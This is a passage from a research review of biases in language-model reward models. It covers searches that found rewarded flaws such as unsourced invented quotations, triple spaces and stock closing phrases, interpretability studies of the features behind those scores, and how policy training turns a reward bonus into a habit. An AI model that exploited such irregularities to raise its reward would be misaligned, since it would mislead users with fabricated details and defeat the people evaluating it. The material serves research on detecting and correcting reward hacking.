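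Differences in quality may also contribute. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more capable than Llama 2 7B or the half-billion-parameter Qwen, so a response typical of it may simply be better. The free constant also complicates these correlations, because they pool responses to many different prompts. If Qwen is relatively good at predicting answers about mathematics, and a reward model gives all such answers high scores, the two will correlate even if style has no effect. Pooling can make a large difference. In Fein and colleagues' work on length, which used another set of prompts, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.32 in absolute value across prompts, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt.

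Dialect provides the clearest evidence that scores for single words may not generalize to longer text. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared how reward models score Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The models gave higher scores to isolated tokens found only in AAVE than to those found only in the standard dialect, but they penalized AAVE in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that depended on the task and the model.

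A leaning toward agency or communion could likewise shrink or reverse in longer text. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of full-length answers to everyday questions, such as whether to move abroad for a job. One answer would stress independence and the other family ties, with equal care and detail. They would then compare the score difference within each pair between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same data. If the Llama-based model's scores consistently favored independence more than the Gemma-based model's did, the one-word result would also hold for ordinary advice. Christian and colleagues have the trained models for such a test but have not reported running it.

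## Searching for unknown biases by testing inputs and outputs

A program can score every one-word answer, but there are too many possible paragraphs to score them all. For longer responses, researchers have to guess which features affect a reward model's scores, which is the hard part, and then test each guess by editing the text. These tests need only the model's inputs and scores, so they work even when nobody can look inside the model.

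### Attributes fixed in advance

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, took their guesses from a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o picked out the words most relevant to an attribute and edited around them, either to make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or to make the lower-scoring one better. The team called an edit a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's ranking and a semifactual if it did not.

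In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but left it ahead of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. Counting such reversals over many pairs shows which of the 15 attributes most affect how a reward model ranks answers. This method can't reveal a preference for something that isn't on the list, such as extra spaces between words, which few people would think to include.

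### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, replaced the list with a search. They measure an attribute A on counterfactual pairs, in which one response has the attribute, the other doesn't, and as little else as possible differs. Two numbers describe the result:

R(A) = average of r(x, response with A) − r(x, response without A)

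J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half

An attribute A is a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) and the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves as the judge in place of human readers, who would cost far more. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the free constant cancels from R(A).

The search runs separately for each topic and has six steps.

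1. Wang and colleagues described 20 topics, such as Python debugging and belief in conspiracy theories. Language models turned each description into a set of user prompts.
2. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. Another language model looked at several scored answers to the same prompt and proposed attributes. Wang and colleagues had reversed the scores, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, and they asked what the bad answers had in common. This steered the model toward features that readers would dislike. They also didn't mention reward models, in case it simply repeated biases it had read about.
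4. GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to add each attribute with minimal other changes, and a program calculated R(A) and J(A) on a small batch of prompts.
5. The program kept the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of those that no other candidate beats on both numbers. A language model then wrote four variations of each survivor, and the search returned to step 4. Five rounds tested 320 attributes per topic.
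6. The last survivors faced held-out prompts and two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people wouldn't mind.

The researchers compared this five-round search with three-round and one-round versions, each with 320 attributes. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, followed by the three-round search. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

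### Ten confirmed biases

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The team then tested each candidate on fresh prompts and required a statistically significant result from at least two of the three rewriters, for both the reward model and the judge. Ten passed. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the three rewriters.

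| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | Reward difference R(A) | Judge win rate J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official or agency, without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Short explanations in parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
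| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behavior | Checklist for reporting the behavior | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
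| Unethical behavior | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

The case is weakest for encouragement to gather evidence and for common mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested the reward model and the judge separately, so an attribute could meet one condition with one rewriter's versions and the other condition with another's. For these two attributes, only one rewriter's versions clearly met both. With another rewriter, the judge chose the version with the attribute slightly more than half the time, and with the third, the reward model's scores didn't clearly favor either version.

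Not everyone would call all ten undesirable. For example, some readers may think it kind to mention professional help to someone who believes contrails are a means of population control, even though the judge usually preferred the answer that didn't mention it.

### Triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. They traced it back through the search.

| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
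|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The line began because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. Neither of the first two attributes is a bias, since the reward model also penalized them. They probably survived because the judge almost never chose them. Repeated words had a win rate of 0.00, the lowest possible, so that attribute was on or near the frontier despite its negative reward difference. A stricter rule that dropped every attribute with a negative R(A) would have ended the line before it reached spacing.

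Wang and colleagues then added triple spaces to answers on all 20 topics. The average effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for requests to draft a workplace email. The mean over the 20 topics, calculated from their figures, is only about +0.07, so a search that pooled all the prompts would probably have missed the bias.

Wang and colleagues observe that the preference for triple spaces mostly appears in conversational prompts that call for plain text, but triple spaces lower the scores of workplace emails and short explanations of science, which are also plain text. One untested possibility is that odd spacing pulls any response toward a middling score, which would help weak responses and hurt good ones. Two of the three political answers they print as examples decline to give an opinion, and such answers may score poorly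 even without the extra spaces. Plotting the effect against the original answer's score would test this.

### Invented details

The quotation bias appeared with prompts about plausible events that never happened. In one example, the original answer says it can't provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The rewrite adds a denial from an editor-in-chief named Jane Doe, whom the rewriter invented.

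Wang and colleagues suspected this was a special case of a broader pattern. They wrote their own attribute, which asked for specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong, and told the rewriters not to change whether the answer complied or refused. Adding the false details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 2.52 means people would choose the fabricated version about 93 percent of the time.

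This is a more serious fault than the spacing, because a policy can easily produce false details. It also shows that the search's wording may describe only part of a bias, so someone still has to read the pairs and try a more general description.

### "Hope this helps!"

One of the 17 candidates from the search was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers about Python debugging when they end with "Hope this helps!" The reward difference was +0.96, +0.93 and +0.88 with the three rewriters, one of the most consistent effects in the study. But the judge's win rate was 0.50 each time, so the phrase did not meet the definition of a bias, and Wang and colleagues did not confirm it.

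The result still matters for irregular scores because the phrase earns about 0.9 points even though the judge found no difference in quality. Between two otherwise even answers, the one with the phrase would win 71 percent of the time. Requiring J(A) to be below 0.5 selects preferences for things that make an answer worse, so it excludes preferences for things that make no difference. Two more of the unconfirmed candidates failed for the same reason, because the reward model clearly favored them but the judge didn't clearly rate them lower.

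Nobody moved the phrase to the start or middle of an answer, so how much of the bonus depends on its position is unknown.

### Separating a systematic weakness from chance

An edit that lowers a model's confidence on 200 pairs might do nothing on the next 200. Zang and colleagues, whose tests of usernames and links were described earlier, built Reward Auditor to determine whether such a drop is systematic. Like Jiang and colleagues, they fix the edits in advance, but their statistics are new.

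For each pair, the loss is the drop in the model's confidence in the better response. As before, the effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

Suppose that an edit causes losses of 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.04 on five pairs (invented numbers). The average is 0.05 and the effect size is about 1.1. If the edit had no systematic effect, each loss could just as easily have been a gain of the same size. A permutation test therefore flips the signs in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed total of 0.25. This happens in two of the 32 sign patterns, the observed one and the one in which all five losses are positive. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

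Real datasets have too many patterns to list, so Reward Auditor draws B of them at random. If c of these look at least as bad as the real data, it sets

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both numbers keeps p from reaching zero and makes the test slightly cautious.

Reward Auditor tests ten edits on every model. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. To allow for this, Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. With ten tests, the standard version reports four effects if four p-values are at or below 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02. The adapted version groups edits to the prompt separately from edits to the responses, and raises the p-value limit in a group where real effects seem common. If about half of the edits in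 a group seem to have no effect, the limit doubles to 0.04.

The team applied this to 26 reward models. The table shows how many models became significantly less confident on chat data after each edit. It leaves out usernames and links, which an earlier section covers.

| Edit | Where | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and similar emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
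| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Translation with Markdown formatting | Responses | 11 |

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed the audit on both kinds of edit. But their results table marks a statistically significant loss of confidence in only 15 models after at least one edit of each kind, and in 22 after at least one edit of either kind.

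Synonyms and translation caused the largest losses, which Zang and colleagues take as a sign that the models match words more than meaning. Part of the loss may be legitimate, because translation can erase differences in style that made one response better. Losses were rarer and smaller for mathematics and code than for chat and safety questions.

The Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched is among the 26. Its confidence in the better response fell with translation and synonyms (effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.45) but rose with longer or Markdown-formatted responses (−0.38 and −0.49). The test detects only drops in confidence, so it misses these gains, even though a large unexplained gain is also an irregularity.

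### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

A different approach is to describe all of a reward model's preferences at once. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) searches for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge choose as the reward model does. It scores a rubric by how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's, measured by KL divergence. If the reward model gives the first response in a pair a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that pair is zero when the judge also gives 0.9, and 0.23 when the judge gives 0.6.

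Their method, ARGO, trains a language model to write such rubrics by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several candidates, a judge applies each one to a set of response pairs, and the model is updated to make the better-matching rubrics more probable. ARGO also rewrites the model's instructions to include what worked and what did not.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, with concrete results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed apparent biases, including a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confirm it confidently. The rubric for the experts' model penalized invented details and long lists of options, and favored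 refusals of under 60 words. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their preferences explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

For the general population, the best rubrics reached about 76 percent agreement on held-out pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices, without the reward model, reached about 64 percent. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices and so gives the search a cleaner target. The comparison may be uneven, though, because they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, which gives an advantage to rubrics trained on that model's labels.

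A rubric with 76 percent agreement is well above the 50 percent that guessing would give, but it still misses about a quarter of the choices. Those are likely to include choices that depend on small irregularities such as triple spaces. Broad criteria such as relevance and tone don't cover these irregularities, and the search is unlikely to add a rule that decides few pairs.

The rubrics also describe only correlations. If confident answers tend to be more complete, a rubric that rewards confidence will agree with a reward model that rewards only completeness. Editing the responses to change one trait at a time shows which trait the model rewards.

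### Explanations tested by editing

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, and checked the explanations by editing the responses. Given a prompt and two scored responses, the explainer proposes behaviors that might account for the higher score. An editing model then adds a proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

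The explainer first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. He and colleagues then collected passing and failing explanations and tuned the explainer to prefer the passing ones. After that, it could explain a new pair without another round of edits.

They evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both edits. The figures in brackets show how often a separate judge, told only the explanation, identified the higher-scoring response.

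| Reward model | Jiang and colleagues' attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% (74.5%) | 35.6% (74.6%) | 48.4% (91.6%) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% (72.1%) | 35.0% (79.2%) | 41.4% (86.2%) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% (73.7%) | 38.1% (76.9%) | 42.9% (86.8%) |

A judge could predict FsfairX's choice from more than 90% of the explanations, but fewer than half of them passed both edits. An explanation can therefore show which response the model chose without identifying what caused that response's score.

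The pass rates are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If edits moved scores up or down at random, half of the explanations would pass each test and about a quarter would pass both. The fixed attributes passed the first test only 25 to 30 percent of the time, which suggests that explanations the editor couldn't apply also count as failures. That would make all the methods look worse than they are. But any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a success.

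He and colleagues looked for biases using 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. Grouping these explanations left six patterns: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, widening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They later used such patterns to retrain the reward models.

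### Limits of the judge, the rewrites and the samples

The search by Wang and colleagues can find only disagreements between the reward model and the judge. If both favor long answers, length won't appear in the results. The researchers expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable, but they tested only one.

Human choices are a better standard, and He and colleagues used them in part. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) directly compares how strongly reward models and people favor responses with more of a given feature. For length, the figure was 60.1 percent for the reward models and 33.7 percent for people. For jargon, it was 47.5 and 20.9 percent. A rule based only on whether a preference exists would not distinguish a model that matched people exactly from one that exceeded them by 26 points.

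Rewrites are the second weak point, because they seldom change only one thing. Wang and colleagues compared the reward differences that their three rewriters produced for the same prompts and attributes, and found correlations between 0.51 and 0.53. One rewriter's results therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. The reward model gives the same text the same score apart from rounding, so most of the rest must come from how each rewriter made the edit. For one unconfirmed candidate, long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the average reward difference was +6.37 with one rewriter and +0.27 with another.

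Many of the original answers were also bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Any added sentence makes such a short answer longer and less abrupt, so the increase of 2.46 to 3.20 points from mentioning a mental health professional may come partly from the extra text. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would separate this effect from the effect of the mention itself.

An example from He and colleagues has a similar problem. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favors a direct answer before any context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response, and its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original response suggested that cattle have wings, so the new opening made it more accurate as well as more direct. The example therefore doesn't show whether accuracy or directness raised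 the score.

A search depends on what its samples contain. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting preferences in a reward model's scores, such as a preference for openings like "Sure". The language model often proposed the right attribute even when noise nearly hid the planted preference, which suggests that it relied partly on what stood out in the text rather than on the scores alone. It often missed attributes that were rare or almost universal in the responses, and did best with those in between. Later rounds can reach attributes that no sample contained, as happened with triple spaces, but only by starting from one that was in the samples.

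The seven topics with candidates are therefore a minimum, and the reward model may still have biases on the other 13. The samples also came from fairly small models. A developer's policy may write quite differently, and its style changes during training. Repeating the search on the policy's own responses, at several points in training, would bring the samples closer to the text that the reward model will score.

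## Reading the cause of a score from inside the model

Researchers can edit a response to show that triple spaces raise its score, but this doesn't show how the network produces the higher score. When a reward model's weights are public, they can trace how the network computes the score and change the intermediate steps.

### Splitting a score into shares

The score is w · h + b, where h is the final hidden state at the last token. The network builds h by addition. It starts from an encoding of the last token, and each layer adds the outputs of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes what has arrived. Because h is a sum, the score is one too:

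score = w · (starting encoding) + w · (output of block 1) + w · (output of block 2) + … + b

Each term is one block's share of the score. Suppose an invented network has two layers, hidden states of two numbers, and w = (2, −1). If the attention block in layer 2 adds (0.5, 0.1) to the hidden state, its share is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. The table gives invented shares for an answer with and without a polite closing phrase.

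| Part of the network | Plain answer | With closing phrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting encoding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Constant b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Score | 2.3 | 3.2 | +0.9 |

The starting encoding has the same share both times because both texts end with the same end-of-text token. More than half of the phrase's bonus enters at the last feed-forward block. But that block may only be passing on something that layer 1 worked out about the phrase, so a share shows where a number entered the sum and not where it came from. (Many networks also rescale the hidden state just before the head. The shares then add up exactly only if that scale is held fixed.)

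### Credit and cause

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a software library around this sum and tried it on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each.

One tool applies the head to the hidden state after every layer. In the Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM it did so earlier, at 64 to 78 percent depending on the type of pair, and the depth varied much more. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which computes 19 separate scores and weights them differently for each prompt. But the library replaces the directions for those 19 scores with their average, so this approximation may account for some of the difference. Even when the gap appears late, earlier layers could hold the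 same information about quality in another direction, because training fits w only to the final hidden state.

Another tool calculates the shares. In both models, the last feed-forward block had one of the ten largest shares in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

The third tool, activation patching, tests for causes. It runs the network on the preferred response, replaces one block's output with that block's output for the rejected response, and records how far the score moves. Testing all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair, while computing the shares takes ten seconds. Nadaf compared the two methods on only three pairs per model, not on all 695. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a block's share and the effect of replacing its output.

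| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if shares predicted causal effects. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but swapping them hardly changed the score. Swapping the feed-forward blocks in the first two layers had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points.

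Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths are redundant, so they make up for a change in one late block, whereas nothing downstream can repair a change in an early one. This can't be true of the last feed-forward block, because no block comes after it. Swapping its output should change the score by the difference between its shares of the two responses' scores, apart from rescaling. If the swap did almost nothing, the block probably had a similar share for both responses, in which case its share is consistent with its causal effect. Or the swap may have missed the last token, which could happen if the two responses differ in length.

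The early effects are also suspiciously large. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 points on average, so a swap that moves the score by 30 points does more than transfer the difference between them. It probably creates a state that never occurs in normal use, with the words of one text and the first layer's output from another. Comparing a text with and without an added closing phrase would be a cleaner test, because in a causal model every hidden state before the phrase is the same in both versions, so a swap can mismatch fewer states.

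Nadaf also looked for directions that represent concepts by comparing hidden states from contrasting texts. Adding the direction for agreement, verbosity or confidence to Skywork's hidden states raised the score. But when Nadaf compared actual texts, Skywork gave lower scores to the more sycophantic, longer and more confident versions. Those comparisons used only two or three pairs per trait, so they may be unrepresentative. It is also doubtful that the directions represent the traits they are named for, because adding the one for hedging raised the score too, and hedging is close to the opposite of confidence. The directions may all share something unrelated to those traits.

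### Sparse autoencoders

Each block processes every kind of text, so its share of the score is little help in identifying which property of a response mattered. The entries of a hidden state, of which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 at each token, are no easier to interpret, because the network spreads each concept over many entries and uses each entry for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list:

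h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant

Researchers call each direction d a feature, and the number f measures how active it is. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping almost every f at zero, so perhaps 50 of 32,000 features are active at once. A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages where that feature is most active. If those passages all express thanks, the label might be "thank you".

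For an autoencoder on the final hidden state, a feature with activity f adds f × (w · d) to the score. If the "thank you" feature has an activity of 2 and w · d is 0.4, it adds 0.8 points. Features in earlier layers affect the score only through later layers, so researchers set a feature's f to zero, run the rest of the network, and see how the score changes.

The sum never matches h perfectly. Whatever the features miss can still affect the score, and no feature gets the credit for it.

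### "Thank you. No problem!"

In an early study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied this to a reward model with about seven billion parameters, built from GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six layers, and searched the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. Because switching off 32,000 features one by one would have taken too long, they estimated every feature's effect from gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes, and then switched off only the top 300.

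Several of the features they found concern stock phrases. One was active on "I don't know", and switching it off raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for repeated text or web addresses, and some raised it when the response said that the user was right and the assistant wrong.

The clearest example of a short addition changing a score comes from Riggs and Brinkmann, who took the correct answer "France's capital is Paris." and added "Thank you. No problem!" within the assistant's response. "Thank you." alone raised the reward, and the full phrase raised it much more. They traced the effect to four features: one for "Thank you!", two for the words of "No problem" when they followed thanks, and one for the punctuation after "thank you".

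Switching off all four features lowered the reward a lot, but not to the level of the plain answer. With the answer worded as "The capital of France is Paris." instead, the reward did return to its original level in two of the edited versions. The features therefore cause much of the bonus, but not all of it. Riggs and Brinkmann put the phrase both before and after the answer but don't compare the two positions.

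They had similar trouble with web addresses. A made-up address scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris, and switching off the five most important features did not close the gap. The autoencoders for later layers also reconstructed the hidden states less well, and their features were harder to interpret.

### Doubts in the comments

The commenter nostalgebraist checked the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. A flat penalty would pick the right response in 83 percent of the web address pairs but only 58 percent of the "I don't know" pairs. nostalgebraist asked what the model did with the exceptions, where the preferred response contained the penalized text. The model might get them wrong, or other features might outweigh the penalty. It might also score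 ordinary responses sensibly and go wrong only on odd, hand-written ones.

Riggs replied that the model is "pretty bad". Its average margin between preferred and rejected responses was 1.04 on the whole dataset and 1.36 on the roughly 136,000 pairs it was trained on. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1.36 means an 80 percent probability that the preferred response is chosen. Switching off the "I don't know" feature moved one score by 1.2 points, almost as much as the average margin on the training pairs. Riggs also blamed inconsistent labels and the weakness of GPT-J. Another commenter did not expect a reward model for ChatGPT to have the same problems.

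Riggs thought the thanks most likely raised the score because the input was odd. Riggs had not checked, but knew of no case in the data where an assistant thanked itself and then answered. The bonus may therefore reflect how the model treats unfamiliar text more than how it scores ordinary politeness.

Another commenter asked whether the autoencoders had been necessary. Developers already look through high-scoring responses, notice that many contain thanks, and test whether thanks raise the score by adding them to other responses. Riggs answered that features can show what else an edit changed. For example, someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also delete its final punctuation, which a punctuation feature would reveal.

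### Formatting features in the first layers

Later studies used newer reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined six built from Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. Most of the top 100 candidate features were in layers 1 to 3.

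That finding and Nadaf's, that the last blocks have the largest shares, can both be true if early layers detect an asterisk or a heading and late layers turn the result into points. However, Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, so later layers could contain formatting features too. Their autoencoders came from the base model and no longer reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well in later layers.

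To test the features, the researchers switched off the top ten and ran the models on RM-Bench, a test that varies formatting separately from correctness. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had richer formatting, fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did, and changed by about one point when the formatting was equal. We would expect this pattern if the features carry a preference for formatting.

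The method replaces hidden states with the autoencoder's approximation, which by itself changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. In the bias search described earlier, "Hope this helps!" raised scores by about 0.9 points, and the approximation error could hide an effect of that size. The main results also don't include a control run that uses the approximation with all features left on.

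The same features can matter differently in different models. Sun and colleagues took ten features they had found in a Skywork model and switched them off in a Tulu model. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent when the wrong answer had richer formatting, but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent when the right answer did. It was now more accurate in the first case, so its preference for richer formatting had slightly reversed.

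### Features for safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses, mostly about safety, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated how closely each of these features related to safety, and 32 received the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80 percent of the time.

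They then used the 32 features to choose training pairs, reversed the labels of those pairs, and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5%, at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5%, by the reward model's margins | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5%, by the safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing the pairs selected using the features damaged safety judgments without harming chat, so the features identify pairs that teach a model about safety. Shi and colleagues changed the data but did not switch off any features, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on them. A language model might have selected pairs equally well by reading them.

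### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the problem of approximation by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, passes the last token's hidden state through the autoencoder's encoder, and computes the score from the features alone:

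score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Every point of the score now comes from a feature, with no loss of accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model built from a full-size Llama. The same version scored 68.4 with a random layer in place of the trained encoder.

As a causal test, the SARM team multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. Changing a weight must change the score wherever the feature is active, so the informative result is that the feature was seldom active in other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts.

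The example passages don't always fit the labels. GPT-4o labeled one feature with a positive weight as communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the passages that activated it was the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which raises the score through this feature. Another feature with a positive weight, labeled as technical and analytical content, was active on boxed mathematical answers, the format that several reward models scored higher in reWordBench.

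### What counts as an explanation

Researchers offer three kinds of evidence for an explanation of this sort: a label, a causal test, and a prediction about new text.

A label describes when a feature is active, and it can be wrong. In Sun and colleagues' study, one feature was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label was "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The top safety feature in SAFER was more active in preferred responses, which in that data are mostly the safer ones, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. That label may reflect the topic of the responses but not the fact that they were refusals. The sample text also skews labels. When Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used movie reviews to study small language models, even a model with no special training on reviews had features labeled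 as opinions on movies. They graded each label by having GPT-4 predict the feature's activity from the label alone, then correlating the prediction with the real activity. This checks the label but doesn't measure the feature's effect on the score.

Switching a feature off does test its effect, but the change may be partial, as with the thanks, or include approximation error. Some irregularities may not have a convenient direction to switch off. Fein and colleagues divide reward-model failures into those that respond to a linear correction and those that don't.

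An explanation is less likely to pass a test by accident when the test is a prediction about new text. Riggs and Brinkmann predicted that admitting a mistake would raise the reward, and it did for three other questions. They also found features that were active on movie titles and famous names. These labels seemed reasonable, but Riggs and Brinkmann could not use the features to change the reward of new prompts. Riggs later suspected that the features responded to items in a list instead.

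So far, these methods have mostly explained preferences that researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues first looked for biases inside the model, in the form of undesirable features that raise the reward, but found the preference for triple spaces by testing inputs and outputs. The earlier experiments "were not as fruitful", though they still consider the approach viable and suggest trying it on the triple spaces. This is practical because their reward model is built from Llama 3.1 8B, for which ready-made autoencoders exist. A good explanation would have to show why the same extra spaces raise the scores of answers about conspiracy theories and lower those of workplace emails.

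## What happens to a model trained on irregular scores

A reward model that gives a few extra points for a polite closing does no harm until a policy is trained on its scores. The policy may then start constantly using a phrase it once used occasionally, or it may barely change. The result depends mainly on the size of the bonus, the strength of the KL penalty and how often the policy used the phrase before training.

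### From a bonus to a habit

Let π₀ be the policy before reinforcement learning and π the policy afterwards. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize, for each prompt x,

average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible policy:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

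Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the result, rewrite the quantity being maximized as β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. (The free constant c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels.)

Now suppose that a feature adds δ to a response's score, and that responses with and without it otherwise score alike. Dividing the total probability of the responses with the feature by that of the others removes Z(x) and leaves

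odds after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same rule to argue that distortions in stressed raters' judgments could grow during training.

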